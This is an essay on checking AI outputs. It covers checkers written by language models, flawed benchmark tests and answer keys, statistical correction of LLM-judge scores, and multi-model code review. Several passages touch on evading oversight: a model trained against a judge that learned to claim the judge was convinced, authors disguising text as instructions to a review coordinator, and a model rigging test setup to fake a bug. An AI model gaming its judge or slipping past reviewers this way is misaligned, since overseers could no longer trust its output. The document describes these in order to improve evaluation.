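A language model can write the checker. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write thousands of checkers for *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*. They started with true theorems and removed one condition from each, which often makes a theorem false. For example, every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but without the condition "greater than 2", the claim is false because 2 is a counterexample.

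For each altered theorem, Gemini wrote a short Python program that tests proposed counterexamples. In the example about primes, the program would check that the number is prime and that it isn't odd. Only 2 passes both tests. After filtering out unusable cases, the researchers had 4,707 altered theorems with working checkers. A check took a median of 132 milliseconds and used no language model.

One of the researchers then examined 177 of the checkers' decisions by hand and agreed with 173 (97.7%). The checkers had accepted 101 counterexamples, of which 99 were valid, and rejected 76, of which 74 were invalid. In one of the two mistaken rejections, the model's instructions gave the wrong way to write a matrix. In the other, the altered theorem was still true, and the model had correctly answered that no counterexample existed.

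The two false accepts are more worrying. One proposed counterexample didn't contradict the theorem's conclusion, and the other described a mathematical object incorrectly. Zouak and colleagues say they traced none of the four disputes to a faulty checker, but it's hard to see how a correct checker could have accepted the first. They acknowledge that the checkers use shortcuts that wouldn't work in every case.

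These checkers are therefore accurate but not sound, which matters when most proposals are wrong. The models in the audit found valid counterexamples roughly half the time, so the figures suggest that the checkers accept about 2% of invalid proposals. If a generator were right in only 10 of 1,000 attempts, checkers with that error rate would accept about 20 wrong answers along with the 10 right ones. The true rate is uncertain because only one person did the audit and two errors in 101 are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

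Even so, this is better than asking a model for a new opinion each time. Zouak and colleagues say that it shifts the dependence on a model without removing it. Gemini's mistakes stay in the code, where people can find and correct them. But a generator that tries many answers, or that researchers train to satisfy the checker, may find a mistake that it can exploit every time. Zouak and colleagues trained models to satisfy the checker and found no sign of such exploitation in their audit.

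### Faulty tests and answer keys

Human-written checks can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that researchers long used to compare coding models. A model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the change. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set's release in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% were found to have serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1%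 had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose to audit, which its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set of 500, and the unaudited problems might contain more. Choosing problems that a model had failed helped find tests that reject correct work, but it would tend to miss tests that accept wrong work, because problems with those tests often look solved.

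A later audit found both kinds in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. A team that merged every change with passing tests could accept such a fix even if no model had approved it.

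Answer keys in mathematics have similar flaws. Experts wrote and checked the very hard problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that most of the flags were probably right. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), came out in June and addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

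These audits are also evidence that a model's review has some value. On SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents and a supervising researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while engineers who examined the same 286 suspicious tasks identified 249. Most of what the agents flagged were real faults in checks that people had trusted. Other people confirmed the faults, so the models helped improve those checks but did not replace them.

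### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker can be perfectly sound and still approve the wrong program. In the online shop, orders of 50 euros or more should ship free, but the code tests `total > 50`. Suppose a model translates the rule into this specification:

$$\text{total} > 50 \Rightarrow \text{shipping} = 0$$

The faulty code satisfies the specification for every possible order, so the proof is valid. But the specification doesn't define what should happen for an order of exactly 50 euros, so the bug remains.

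This risk grows when models write the specification, as they often do. Yin describes Safe, a system that uses Lean to check the steps of a model's mathematical reasoning. An LLM translates each step into a formal statement. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes that statement, but not that the statement means the same as the original step. Someone still has to check the translation, though it is usually shorter than the work and easier to inspect.

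Yin's own mathematics system had the same weakness. An LLM broke each problem into parts, and an exact checker tested the results. The checker passed all 42 of its own tests. But on 20 complete problems, the system scored 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the same kind of model working alone solved all 20 each time. The LLM had often divided the problems wrongly, so the checker was testing answers to the wrong questions. The experiment couldn't have shown an improvement, because the model alone had a perfect score, but it does show that adding an accurate checker can make a system worse.

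Writing a good specification is hard for people as well. Dantas and colleagues describe turning vague requirements into precise ones as a major obstacle to formal verification. A model can help by drafting the specification or suggesting edge cases, such as an order of exactly 50 euros. The shop must then decide whether that order should ship free, because a proof cannot settle that question.

### The lost root

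Even a correct specification can leave a gap if the checker tests only the answers it receives. Take the equation

$$x^2 = 2x$$

Asked to solve $x^2 = 2x$, a model divides both sides by $x$ and answers $x = 2$. The checker substitutes 2, finds that both sides equal 4, and passes the answer. But 0 is also a solution, which the model lost because dividing by $x$ is valid only when $x$ isn't zero. The checker misses the error because it tests only the solutions it is given.

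The difference can be written in logic. Let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ solves the equation, and let $C$ be the set of proposed answers. Substitution establishes correctness:

$$\forall c \in C:\; P(c)$$

It doesn't establish completeness:

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow x \in C$$

A solver can check completeness by rewriting the equation as $x(x - 2) = 0$. A product is zero only when one of its factors is, so the full set of solutions is {0, 2}. Comparing this with the proposed set {2} shows that 0 is missing. Yin reports the same failure in a harder problem, where the system proposed only 2, the right answer was 0 and 2, and the substitution check passed.

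Solvers can also miss roots. One SWE-bench problem concerns SymPy, a widely used Python library for exact mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose $n$th power leaves a given remainder. In the reported case, it had to find $x$ such that $x^5$ and 289 leave the same remainder when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, that remainder is zero and $x = 0$ is a solution, but the function didn't return it. Until developers fixed the bug, a checker that relied on this function would have treated 0 as an extra root and rejected a complete answer.

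Yin argues that testing more values can never turn a correctness check into a completeness check. This is true when the possible values are infinite, but not when there are few enough to test them all. If the shop accepts orders up to 1,000 euros, there are 100,001 possible totals in whole cents, including zero. A computer can test them all in moments, if the specification gives the right shipping charge for each one.

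People usually want code review to be complete, because a verdict of "no bugs" is a claim about every input. Passing tests support that claim only for the inputs they cover. Similarly, a counterexample checker can confirm that a proposed counterexample disproves a theorem, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove the theorem true.

### Who checks the checker?

People who need a checker because they don't trust a model can reasonably ask why they should trust the checker, and the same question applies to every further checker they add. Yin suggests that such a chain can stop at the core of a proof system, a definition or an agreed standard. A laboratory, for example, compares its scales with a reference weight, and the chain of comparisons ends at a unit that people have defined.

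Checks that end at these stopping points can still go wrong. A technician can misread the scales even though the definition of a kilogram can't be mistaken. The core of a proof checker can contain a bug, though the core is usually small and applies the same few rules to every proof. The chain is useful because each step should leave a smaller or more familiar question. For example, one small program that thousands of people use is easier to examine than thousands of separate proofs.

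A team can also stop when another check would cost more than it is likely to save. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the checker has a serious fault, an audit has a 50% chance of finding it, and the fault would cost 100,000 euros. The audit is then worth up to

$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times 100{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

euros. A company might reasonably skip it for a tool that formats reports and insist on it for one that approves payments.

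Such a decision should remain open to revision. Three expert reviews per problem probably seemed enough for SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but OpenAI had reason to look again when increasingly capable models kept failing. Unexpected results like these can reveal a fault in the check as well as in the work.

### Work that no such check can settle

In many tasks, software can check only some parts. Yin's company-style example is a checker for printed designs. It measures an image's size and resolution, counts its colours and tests whether the edges match when the pattern repeats. It leaves a person to judge whether the design looks good. It reports skipped tests separately instead of counting them as passes.

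Software can likewise check only some parts of a scientific paper. It can recalculate a percentage, look up a citation and, if the data are available, rerun an analysis. It can't determine from the text alone whether the researchers recorded the data honestly, and there is no formula for whether the question was worth studying. Repeating the experiment could help check the data, but may cost far more than any review.

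An essay's persuasiveness or a software design's likely lifespan may have no suitable check when someone has to decide. Kambhampati and colleagues allow LLM critics for questions of style but claim no guarantee for them. They also discuss an experiment in which a model criticised and revised its own writing, and say that without a formal measure of quality it is hard to tell whether the criticism was any good. Readers could compare the drafts without knowing which was which, but the check would then depend on those readers' preferences, and another group might prefer the other draft.

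## Checking the judge on a sample instead of checking every output

When outputs can't be checked automatically and expert review of every one costs too much, a team can still check the judge. People label a random sample of outputs as good or wrong, and the team compares their labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate how often the judge errs. This sampling audit can show whether the errors are rare enough to accept. An online shop might tolerate errors in one of every twelve product descriptions, but probably not in that share of refunds.

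### Correcting the pass rate

A judge's pass rate is the share of outputs it accepts. False accepts and false rejects usually make this differ from the share that is good. Its sensitivity is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong outputs it rejects. If $\theta$ is the true share of good outputs, then

$$\text{pass rate} = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity})$$

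Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

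Suppose a judge accepts 80% of outputs, and an audit finds that it accepts 95% of good work and rejects 70% of wrong work. The true rate is then $(0.80 + 0.70 - 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 - 1) = 0.50/0.65$, or 76.9%. For 1,000 outputs, the rounded numbers are:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 731 | 38 | 769 |
| Wrong | 69 | 162 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

About 8.7% of the accepted outputs are wrong (69.2 of 800 before rounding), and about 19% of the rejected ones are good.

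The uncorrected pass rate overstates quality by three points here. With the same judge, it would understate quality if more than about 86% of the work were good. It also makes improvements look smaller than they are, because a ten-point rise in the share of good work raises the pass rate by only 6.5 points.

### Is the judge worth using at all?

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a sample. In one case, Lee and colleagues calculate that a team needs about 200 labels to get a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

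The team could also ignore the judge and count how many of the 200 labelled outputs are good. Lee and colleagues compared this count with the correction for seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, and the count was more precise for all seven. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both for the correction to be more precise than the count, even in the most favourable case, when about half the outputs are good. GPT-4.1-mini met the condition on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

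The correction does poorly partly because it uses the labels only to measure the judge. It ignores what they show directly about the share of good work. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses both kinds of information. For a pass rate, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \text{judge's pass rate on unlabelled work} + \text{average of (human label} - \text{judge's verdict)}$$

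where the average runs over the labelled sample, and "good" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0. Suppose people accept 154 of 200 outputs and the judge accepts 160 of the same 200. The judge is three points too generous, so if it accepts 80% of another 1,000 outputs, the estimate is 77%.

This works however good or bad the judge is. A poor judge widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample of the work in question. PPI++, a refined version, multiplies the judge's contribution by a number $\lambda$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a suitable $\lambda$ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human labels alone.

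Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of each method. Applied to the example, with 200 random labels and 1,000 further verdicts, their formulas give these margins:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±7.3 points |
| Human labels alone | ±5.8 points |
| PPI | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ with the best $\lambda$ | ±4.6 points |

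With PPI++, the 200 labels are about as informative as 328 labels without a judge. That usefully reduces the labeling, but people still need to label a few hundred outputs.

### Why a weaker judge can't save more than half the labels

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove how large this saving can be. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of each human label by at most

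$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers. In that case $\tau$ is at most 2, so the team needs at least half as many labels as it would without a judge.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge makes 100 mistakes. If the judge accepts every answer, its verdicts are correct 90% of the time but contain no information about which answers are wrong. The best possible judge with 100 mistakes rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Half its rejections are then false, and $\tau$ is 1.8.

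The bound assumes that each score is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. In tests on MMLU's exam questions, $\tau$ stayed below 2 except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On a chatbot benchmark, it stayed below 2 for every model. Letting the judge return a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, and $\tau$ slightly exceeded 2 for one model that was five points less accurate than its judge.

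This matters most for new frontier models, because the judge is often an older and weaker model. An uncorrected judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A gets those 80 and five more right, and model B gets those 80 and ten more right. If both are graded against the judge's answers, A scores 95 and B scores 90, because a model loses a point whenever it is right and the judge is wrong.

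High overall agreement doesn't rule out such reversals. Dorner and colleagues show that if all we know is that a judge is right 85% of the time on each model's answers, we can be sure which of two models is better only when their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

The result is less discouraging for code and proofs, which can be easier to check than to produce. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the generator, the upper limit on $\tau$ rises from 2 to 4. The judge in the worked example makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the generator, but its $\tau$ is only 1.9.

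### When the sample contains no errors

A team may want to show that errors among accepted outputs are very rare. It can draw a random sample of accepted work and check each item. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ checks is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the rule of three:

$$e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the team finds no errors in 300 checks, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 checks without an error.

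A single error in those 3,000 checks raises the bound to about 0.16%, and the team would need about 4,700 checks in total, with no further errors, to support the original claim. Even a judge with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would get through 3,000 checks without an error only 22% of the time. Teams should therefore fix the number of checks in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data, because stopping when the results look good can make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

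Rare but severe errors are the hardest to catch by sampling. If one accepted output in 10,000 contains a severe error, a random weekly sample of 300 will include one about once every 33 weeks. A team can check risky categories, such as changes to payment code, more often and weight the results to estimate the overall error rate, but it has to know which categories are risky.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly audit of about 300 items in a working system. It samples explanations that the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped, with extra weight on newer catalogue items. Throughout a large online test, the judge's agreement with the human majority stayed within the range for individual human raters. The human reviewers still repeatedly found kinds of failure that the agreement scores would not have shown, and experts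 revised the guidelines when a pattern recurred. Reading the sampled outputs can therefore be as useful as counting their errors.

### Letting the judge decline a case

An average error rate doesn't show that some verdicts are much more doubtful than others. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let a judge decide only the cases where its confidence is high enough. The judges form a cascade from cheap to stronger models. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict, and a team could then send the case to a person.

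The guarantee is that, among the cases the system decides, it agrees with the human majority at least as often as a chosen target. To set the confidence threshold, Jung and colleagues use a set of human-labelled comparisons:

1. They start with a very high threshold, so that the judge decides only a few cases, and count its disagreements with people.
2. From that count they calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. This is the calculation behind the rule of three, extended to samples that contain errors.
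3. They lower the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the limit.

The threshold will be too low if the labelled sample happens to be unusually easy. Jung and colleagues limit the chance of this to 10%.

The method also needs a good measure of confidence. GPT-4 was overconfident, both in the probability it gave its own verdict and in the confidence it stated when asked. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times, each time with examples of how people had labelled other cases, and averaged the probabilities. This halved GPT-4's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its agreement with people.

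In a test on pairs of summaries, the system had a target of 90% agreement and used 500 labelled examples to set its thresholds. Over 1,000 random splits, it met the target 90.8% of the time and decided 55.7% of cases. Choosing the GPT-4 threshold that just reached 90% on the labelled examples, without the upper bound, met the target only 47.5% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, the system decided 63.2% of cases, and models weaker than GPT-4 made most of those decisions.

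If people handled the undecided cases, they would still have to label about 443 of every 1,000 summaries. The system would decide the other 557, and up to about 56 of those verdicts could differ from the human majority without breaking the guarantee. The undecided cases also tend to be harder for people. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of raters chose the majority answer in the undecided cases, compared with 90.2% in the decided ones.

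### When the work changes

Each of these methods assumes that some measure of the judge's errors is the same on the unlabelled work as on the labelled sample. For the correction formula, the measures are sensitivity and specificity, and for PPI, it is the judge's average error.

Suppose the share of good work in the example falls from 77% to 50%, but the judge still recognises good and wrong work as well as before. It now accepts 62.5% of outputs. The correction formula gives exactly 50%, while PPI, still using last month's labels, subtracts three points and gives 59.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula for this reason, despite its wider intervals. A team that labels a fresh random sample each month avoids this problem and can use PPI, which is more precise.

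The correction formula fails when the new work is harder to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the judge's error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

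The correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. A judge that guesses at random has a $J$ of zero. Because the formula divides by $J$, an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.5 points when $J$ is 0.65 and about 11 points when it is 0.09. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points, three times the true figure.

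*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or correct them informally. Fiedler asks researchers to state whether and how they corrected their scores, where the labels came from, and what the confidence intervals cover. Fiedler also asks them to report sensitivity, specificity and $J$ separately for each model in a comparison. If $J$ is low or differs greatly between models, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result.

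These checks also have to continue after deployment. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when the cases it receives change.

### When the judge changes

A provider may update the judge's model without notice, which can change its scores even when the work hasn't changed. To detect this, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly running the judge on a fixed set of items with human labels. If scores fall only on new work, the work has probably changed, but if they also move on the fixed set, the judge has probably changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set after every change of provider, model version or settings, and returning to the old version if reliability drops noticeably.

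Two judges can agree on most items and still give quite different scores. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), DeepSeek and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 91.6% of 3,000 responses from financial models. But the models scored four to fifteen points higher when Claude was the judge, because DeepSeek tended to reject answers that a person accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers that the person rejected. A team that changes its judge therefore can't compare new scores with old ones until it has run both judges on the same work.

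The researchers also checked the judges without labelling every response. One of them, without seeing the verdicts, labelled all 252 responses on which the judges disagreed and 252 on which they agreed. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. These figures imply that both judges differed from the person on about 5% of all responses, more than half of each judge's total errors. Checking only the disagreements would have missed these shared errors, which also make agreement within a panel weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

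### Work optimised against the judge

Measured error rates may also stop applying if a generator is trained on the judge's verdicts or repeatedly revises its work in response to them. Either process can favour outputs that the judge wrongly accepts, so the judge may reject a much smaller share of bad outputs than it did in the original audit.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested a mild version of this. A model revised 40 items over six rounds using one judge's feedback. The researchers compared these with 20 items that had received only generic revision, using a judge from another model family to score both groups. They found no moderate or large gain specific to the first judge, and could rule out a gain of 0.26 standard deviations or more.

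This is reassuring for a few rounds of revision, but training involves many more attempts and changes the generator itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained to argue alone learned to announce that the judge was convinced. After such training, a team should label a new random sample of the model's output, because the earlier labels don't cover tricks it has learned since.

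### When the human labels are wrong

Lee and colleagues assume that the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if some are wrong, the measured sensitivity and specificity describe how often the judge agrees with the labellers, not how often it is right.

Even a small human error rate can distort the results. Suppose the people in the worked example mislabel 5% of good outputs and 5% of wrong ones, independently of the judge. The judge's measured specificity falls from 70% to about 60%, because 15% of the outputs that people label wrong are actually good, and the judge correctly accepts nearly all of those. The correction formula then estimates that 74.2% of outputs are good, instead of 76.9%. Collecting more labels would narrow the interval around this estimate but would not remove the error.

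If the team knows the human error rates, it can correct for them too, provided that human and judge errors are independent among outputs with the same true answer. This may not hold for subtle bugs that both people and models tend to miss. The judge then looks better than it is, because the human labels count some of its false accepts as correct. People should label the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts so that the verdicts don't influence them, but they may still make the same mistakes on their own.

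Sometimes the "human" labels come partly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The researchers acknowledge that their agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. Faulty tests cause the same problem when a team uses them in place of human labels. The team can estimate how often the labels are wrong by reviewing some of them more carefully, but it will still miss any mistake that both reviews make.

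## Systems that combine models, rules and outside checks

The builders of the four code-review systems below have published evidence such as how many faults the models reported, how often engineers overrode the models, and examples of bugs that people had missed, but no full audit of the kind just described. Most of these systems have handled far more work than VReAct (five questions) or HAIMEDA (six reports). In mathematics and machine-learning research, outside experts have examined some of the output closely, and their findings show more clearly where errors get through.

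### Cloudflare's seven reviewers

Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, first tried several existing AI review tools and found them too inflexible for a company of its size. Its engineers then put a code change into a single prompt and asked a model to find bugs, but got many vague suggestions and reports of syntax errors that didn't exist. *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system Cloudflare built instead, in which up to seven specialist models review each proposed code change. They cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules and the instruction files that coding agents use. A stronger model, the coordinator, then removes duplicates, drops findings it classifies as speculative, rereads the source code to check uncertain findings, and posts one comment with a decision.

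Ordinary code sets limits around these models. It normally assigns one general reviewer and the coordinator to a change of ten lines or fewer, and it assigns the whole team to any change that exceeds 100 lines or touches a security-related file. It also stops slow reviewers and strips out tags that an author could use to disguise text as instructions to the coordinator. Under a fixed rubric, any critical finding blocks the merge, while a single warning doesn't. But models decide which findings are critical, so the rubric only makes the system act consistently on their judgments.

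Some of these rules make problems easier to miss. Before any model sees a change, code removes lock files, which list the exact versions of the outside packages a program uses, and most files marked as generated by a tool. Based on Cloudflare's description of the filter, someone could hide an ordinary file from all the reviewers by putting the "generated" marker in its first few lines. The size rule would also send the online shop's shipping bug, a single wrong character, to the smallest team. Sorting changes by size may be a reasonable way to save money, but size is a poor measure of how much harm a change can do.

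In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests and reported 159,103 findings, at an average cost of $1.19 per review. Cloudflare claims "impressive accuracy" but gives no accuracy figure. It is proudest that engineers overrode the system, by commenting "break glass", only 288 times, or on 0.6% of merge requests.

A low override rate is weak evidence of accuracy. Engineers mainly need the override when the system blocks a change, but the 0.6% is a share of all merge requests, including those the system approved. Engineers who disagree with a finding can also avoid an override by replying "won't fix", which the system treats as resolving the finding, or by making a needless edit. Nobody overrides an approval, so the figure doesn't measure bugs that the reviewers missed.

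The counts of findings don't measure accuracy either, because a finding counts whether or not the bug exists. Cloudflare also misreads them when it says that the security reviewer has the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%. Its table gives 4% for security (484 out of 11,985) but 8.6% for code quality (6,460 out of 74,898).

The company acknowledges that its reviewers tend to miss the reasons behind a design, the effects of a change on other systems, and bugs that depend on timing. It doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. Its post includes no test with the coordinator or a specialist removed. The only hint of what these components add is the comparison with the earlier one-model attempt, which also had a worse prompt and less access to the code.

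### Counting false alarms with a second model

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* describes a system that one team used on more than 500 pull requests. The team's software consists of 22 services, each with a reviewer agent and a developer agent. The reviewer is told to assume that the code contains errors. The developer defends the code and marks each finding as valid, invalid or ambiguous. Ambiguous findings go to a person.

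The developer agent has to back up its rejections with evidence from the code, and some of that evidence is easy to check. In one case, the reviewer flagged a component as unused because nothing in the change referred to it, but the developer agent found two places elsewhere in the code that imported it. Anyone can confirm this with a text search, so the rejection doesn't rest on the model's opinion alone.

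The system's builder reports a false positive rate of about 7%, compared with 30% to 60% when one model reviewed the same code in a single pass. A finding counts as a false positive here if the developer agent rejects it with evidence, so the rate measures how often one model disputes another, and it would be zero if the developer agent accepted everything. Because the developer agent decides which findings count as false positives, it can't be the reason the rate fell. If the fall is real, it probably comes from the specialised reviewers.

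People check about 10% of the rejected findings each week, which can reveal real bugs that the developer agent dismissed. This check misses the false alarms that waste developers' time, because both agents wrongly accepted them and they were marked valid. In nine consecutive pull requests, the agents marked 101 findings valid, eight invalid and three ambiguous. Someone would have to check the 101 findings marked valid to learn how often the system misleads developers.

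Several of those findings look important, including a permission check that tested the wrong kind of identifier and a background job that would have sent the same email every day. The builder also acknowledges that the figures are self-reported and that nobody has compared the system with human reviewers on the same changes. Without that comparison, or a test on planted bugs, we don't know how many errors both agents missed.

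### Panels from competing developers

Comfy, the company behind the image-generation tool ComfyUI, built its code reviewer on the idea that models from one developer share blind spots. Comfy's *How we got four rival AI labs to fight* describes a panel with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot. Each model reads a change twice, once assuming it is broken and once looking for unusual inputs that would break it. A judge, Claude Opus, compares the eight reviews with the changed files and reports at most ten findings. The panel has reviewed about 110 pull requests.

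The prompts are stored in a separate repository that the person submitting a change can't edit. This code boundary prevents a problem with GitHub's Copilot, whose review instructions can come from the branch it is reviewing. The limit of ten findings is also a code boundary, but a less helpful one. The engineer says that some changes have 14 real problems, in which case the last four are left out.

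The panel's best catch was a bug in shared code for sorting long lists. If the sort direction was blank or misspelled, the code silently reversed the order, so users could have missed items or seen them twice. Two people had already approved the change. Four of the eight reviews, by models from three developers, flagged the same line.

This is good evidence that models can catch a bug that people missed, but it doesn't show that a panel needs models from several developers, because a model from any of the three might have caught it alone. Another change provides better evidence for mixing developers, because only Claude noticed that an image provider accepts a single image, and only GPT-5 Codex noticed that the code dropped a content-moderation setting. The engineer goes too far in writing that four models from one lab would have missed both bugs, since a panel of Claude models would presumably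 have included the one that caught the first.

The engineer admits that nobody has compared the panel with four runs of one strong model, and that none of the results come from a benchmark. Song's closest comparison was between a mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Mozilla.ai's *The Star Chamber*, published in February 2026, describes an advisory panel in which Claude, GPT and Gemini review code separately and return their findings in a fixed format. Software groups the findings by how many models raised them, and the developer decides what to do. Separate "semantic validators" enforce rules such as never storing passwords in the code, and can block the work. The post doesn't make clear whether these validators are ordinary programs or models, so a block could come from an exact check or from a model's judgment.

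In the main example, the panel reviewed its own code. All three models agreed on three problems, including a risk that secret keys would appear in error messages, and the developer judged them real and fixed them. But the panel was running in debate mode, where each model reads an anonymous summary of the others' findings before the next round, so the agreement is weaker evidence than three separate reports would have been. The developer's own judgment is the only check on the findings.

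### Reproducing a suspected bug

Cloudflare's coordinator and Comfy's judge both check findings by reading code. A stronger check is to reproduce the bug. The reviewer specifies an input, the correct output and the wrong output the bug would produce. Separate software then runs an isolated copy of the program on that input, and the system reports the bug only if the wrong output appears.

Comfy's sorting bug would be easy to confirm this way. A test could ask for the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in ascending order but leave the sort direction blank. If the program returns 3, 2, 1, the output shows that the order is reversed, without relying on a model's judgment.

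Whether the behaviour is wrong still depends on the specification, as it did for the online shop's 50-euro order. Security flaws are often clearer, because almost no specification would allow a stranger to read a customer's data or crash a server with one request.

A model that controls the set-up of a test could switch off the login check and then produce a false proof that strangers can get in. The controlling software should therefore fix the test conditions and let the model control only the input.

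Reproduction can greatly reduce false reports, but it can also discard real bugs. Suppose a reviewer suspects 100 bugs, of which 60 are real. Tests reproduce 45 of the real ones and, because of a faulty set-up, appear to confirm one that isn't. The system then reports 46 bugs, and the share of false reports falls from 40% to about 2%. But it also holds back 15 real bugs. Many of these might depend on timing, a kind of bug Cloudflare says its reviewers struggle with. Marking such cases "unresolved" would be safer than dropping them. Reproduction also can't catch bugs that no reviewer suspects.

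### When people review less of the code

Adding AI reviewers can also change how much people review. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times.

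| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that includes a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These are shares of a growing total. If the 3.1-fold growth applies to that total, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

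This company was unusually eager to adopt AI and set no limit on spending per developer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at code from 224 organisations and found a smaller change. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

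According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM tells its coding agents that people must not review code. In the same study's survey, developers who used AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. AI review may still save time, because the teams with the biggest backlogs may be the most likely to adopt it.

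### Why flat revert rates prove little

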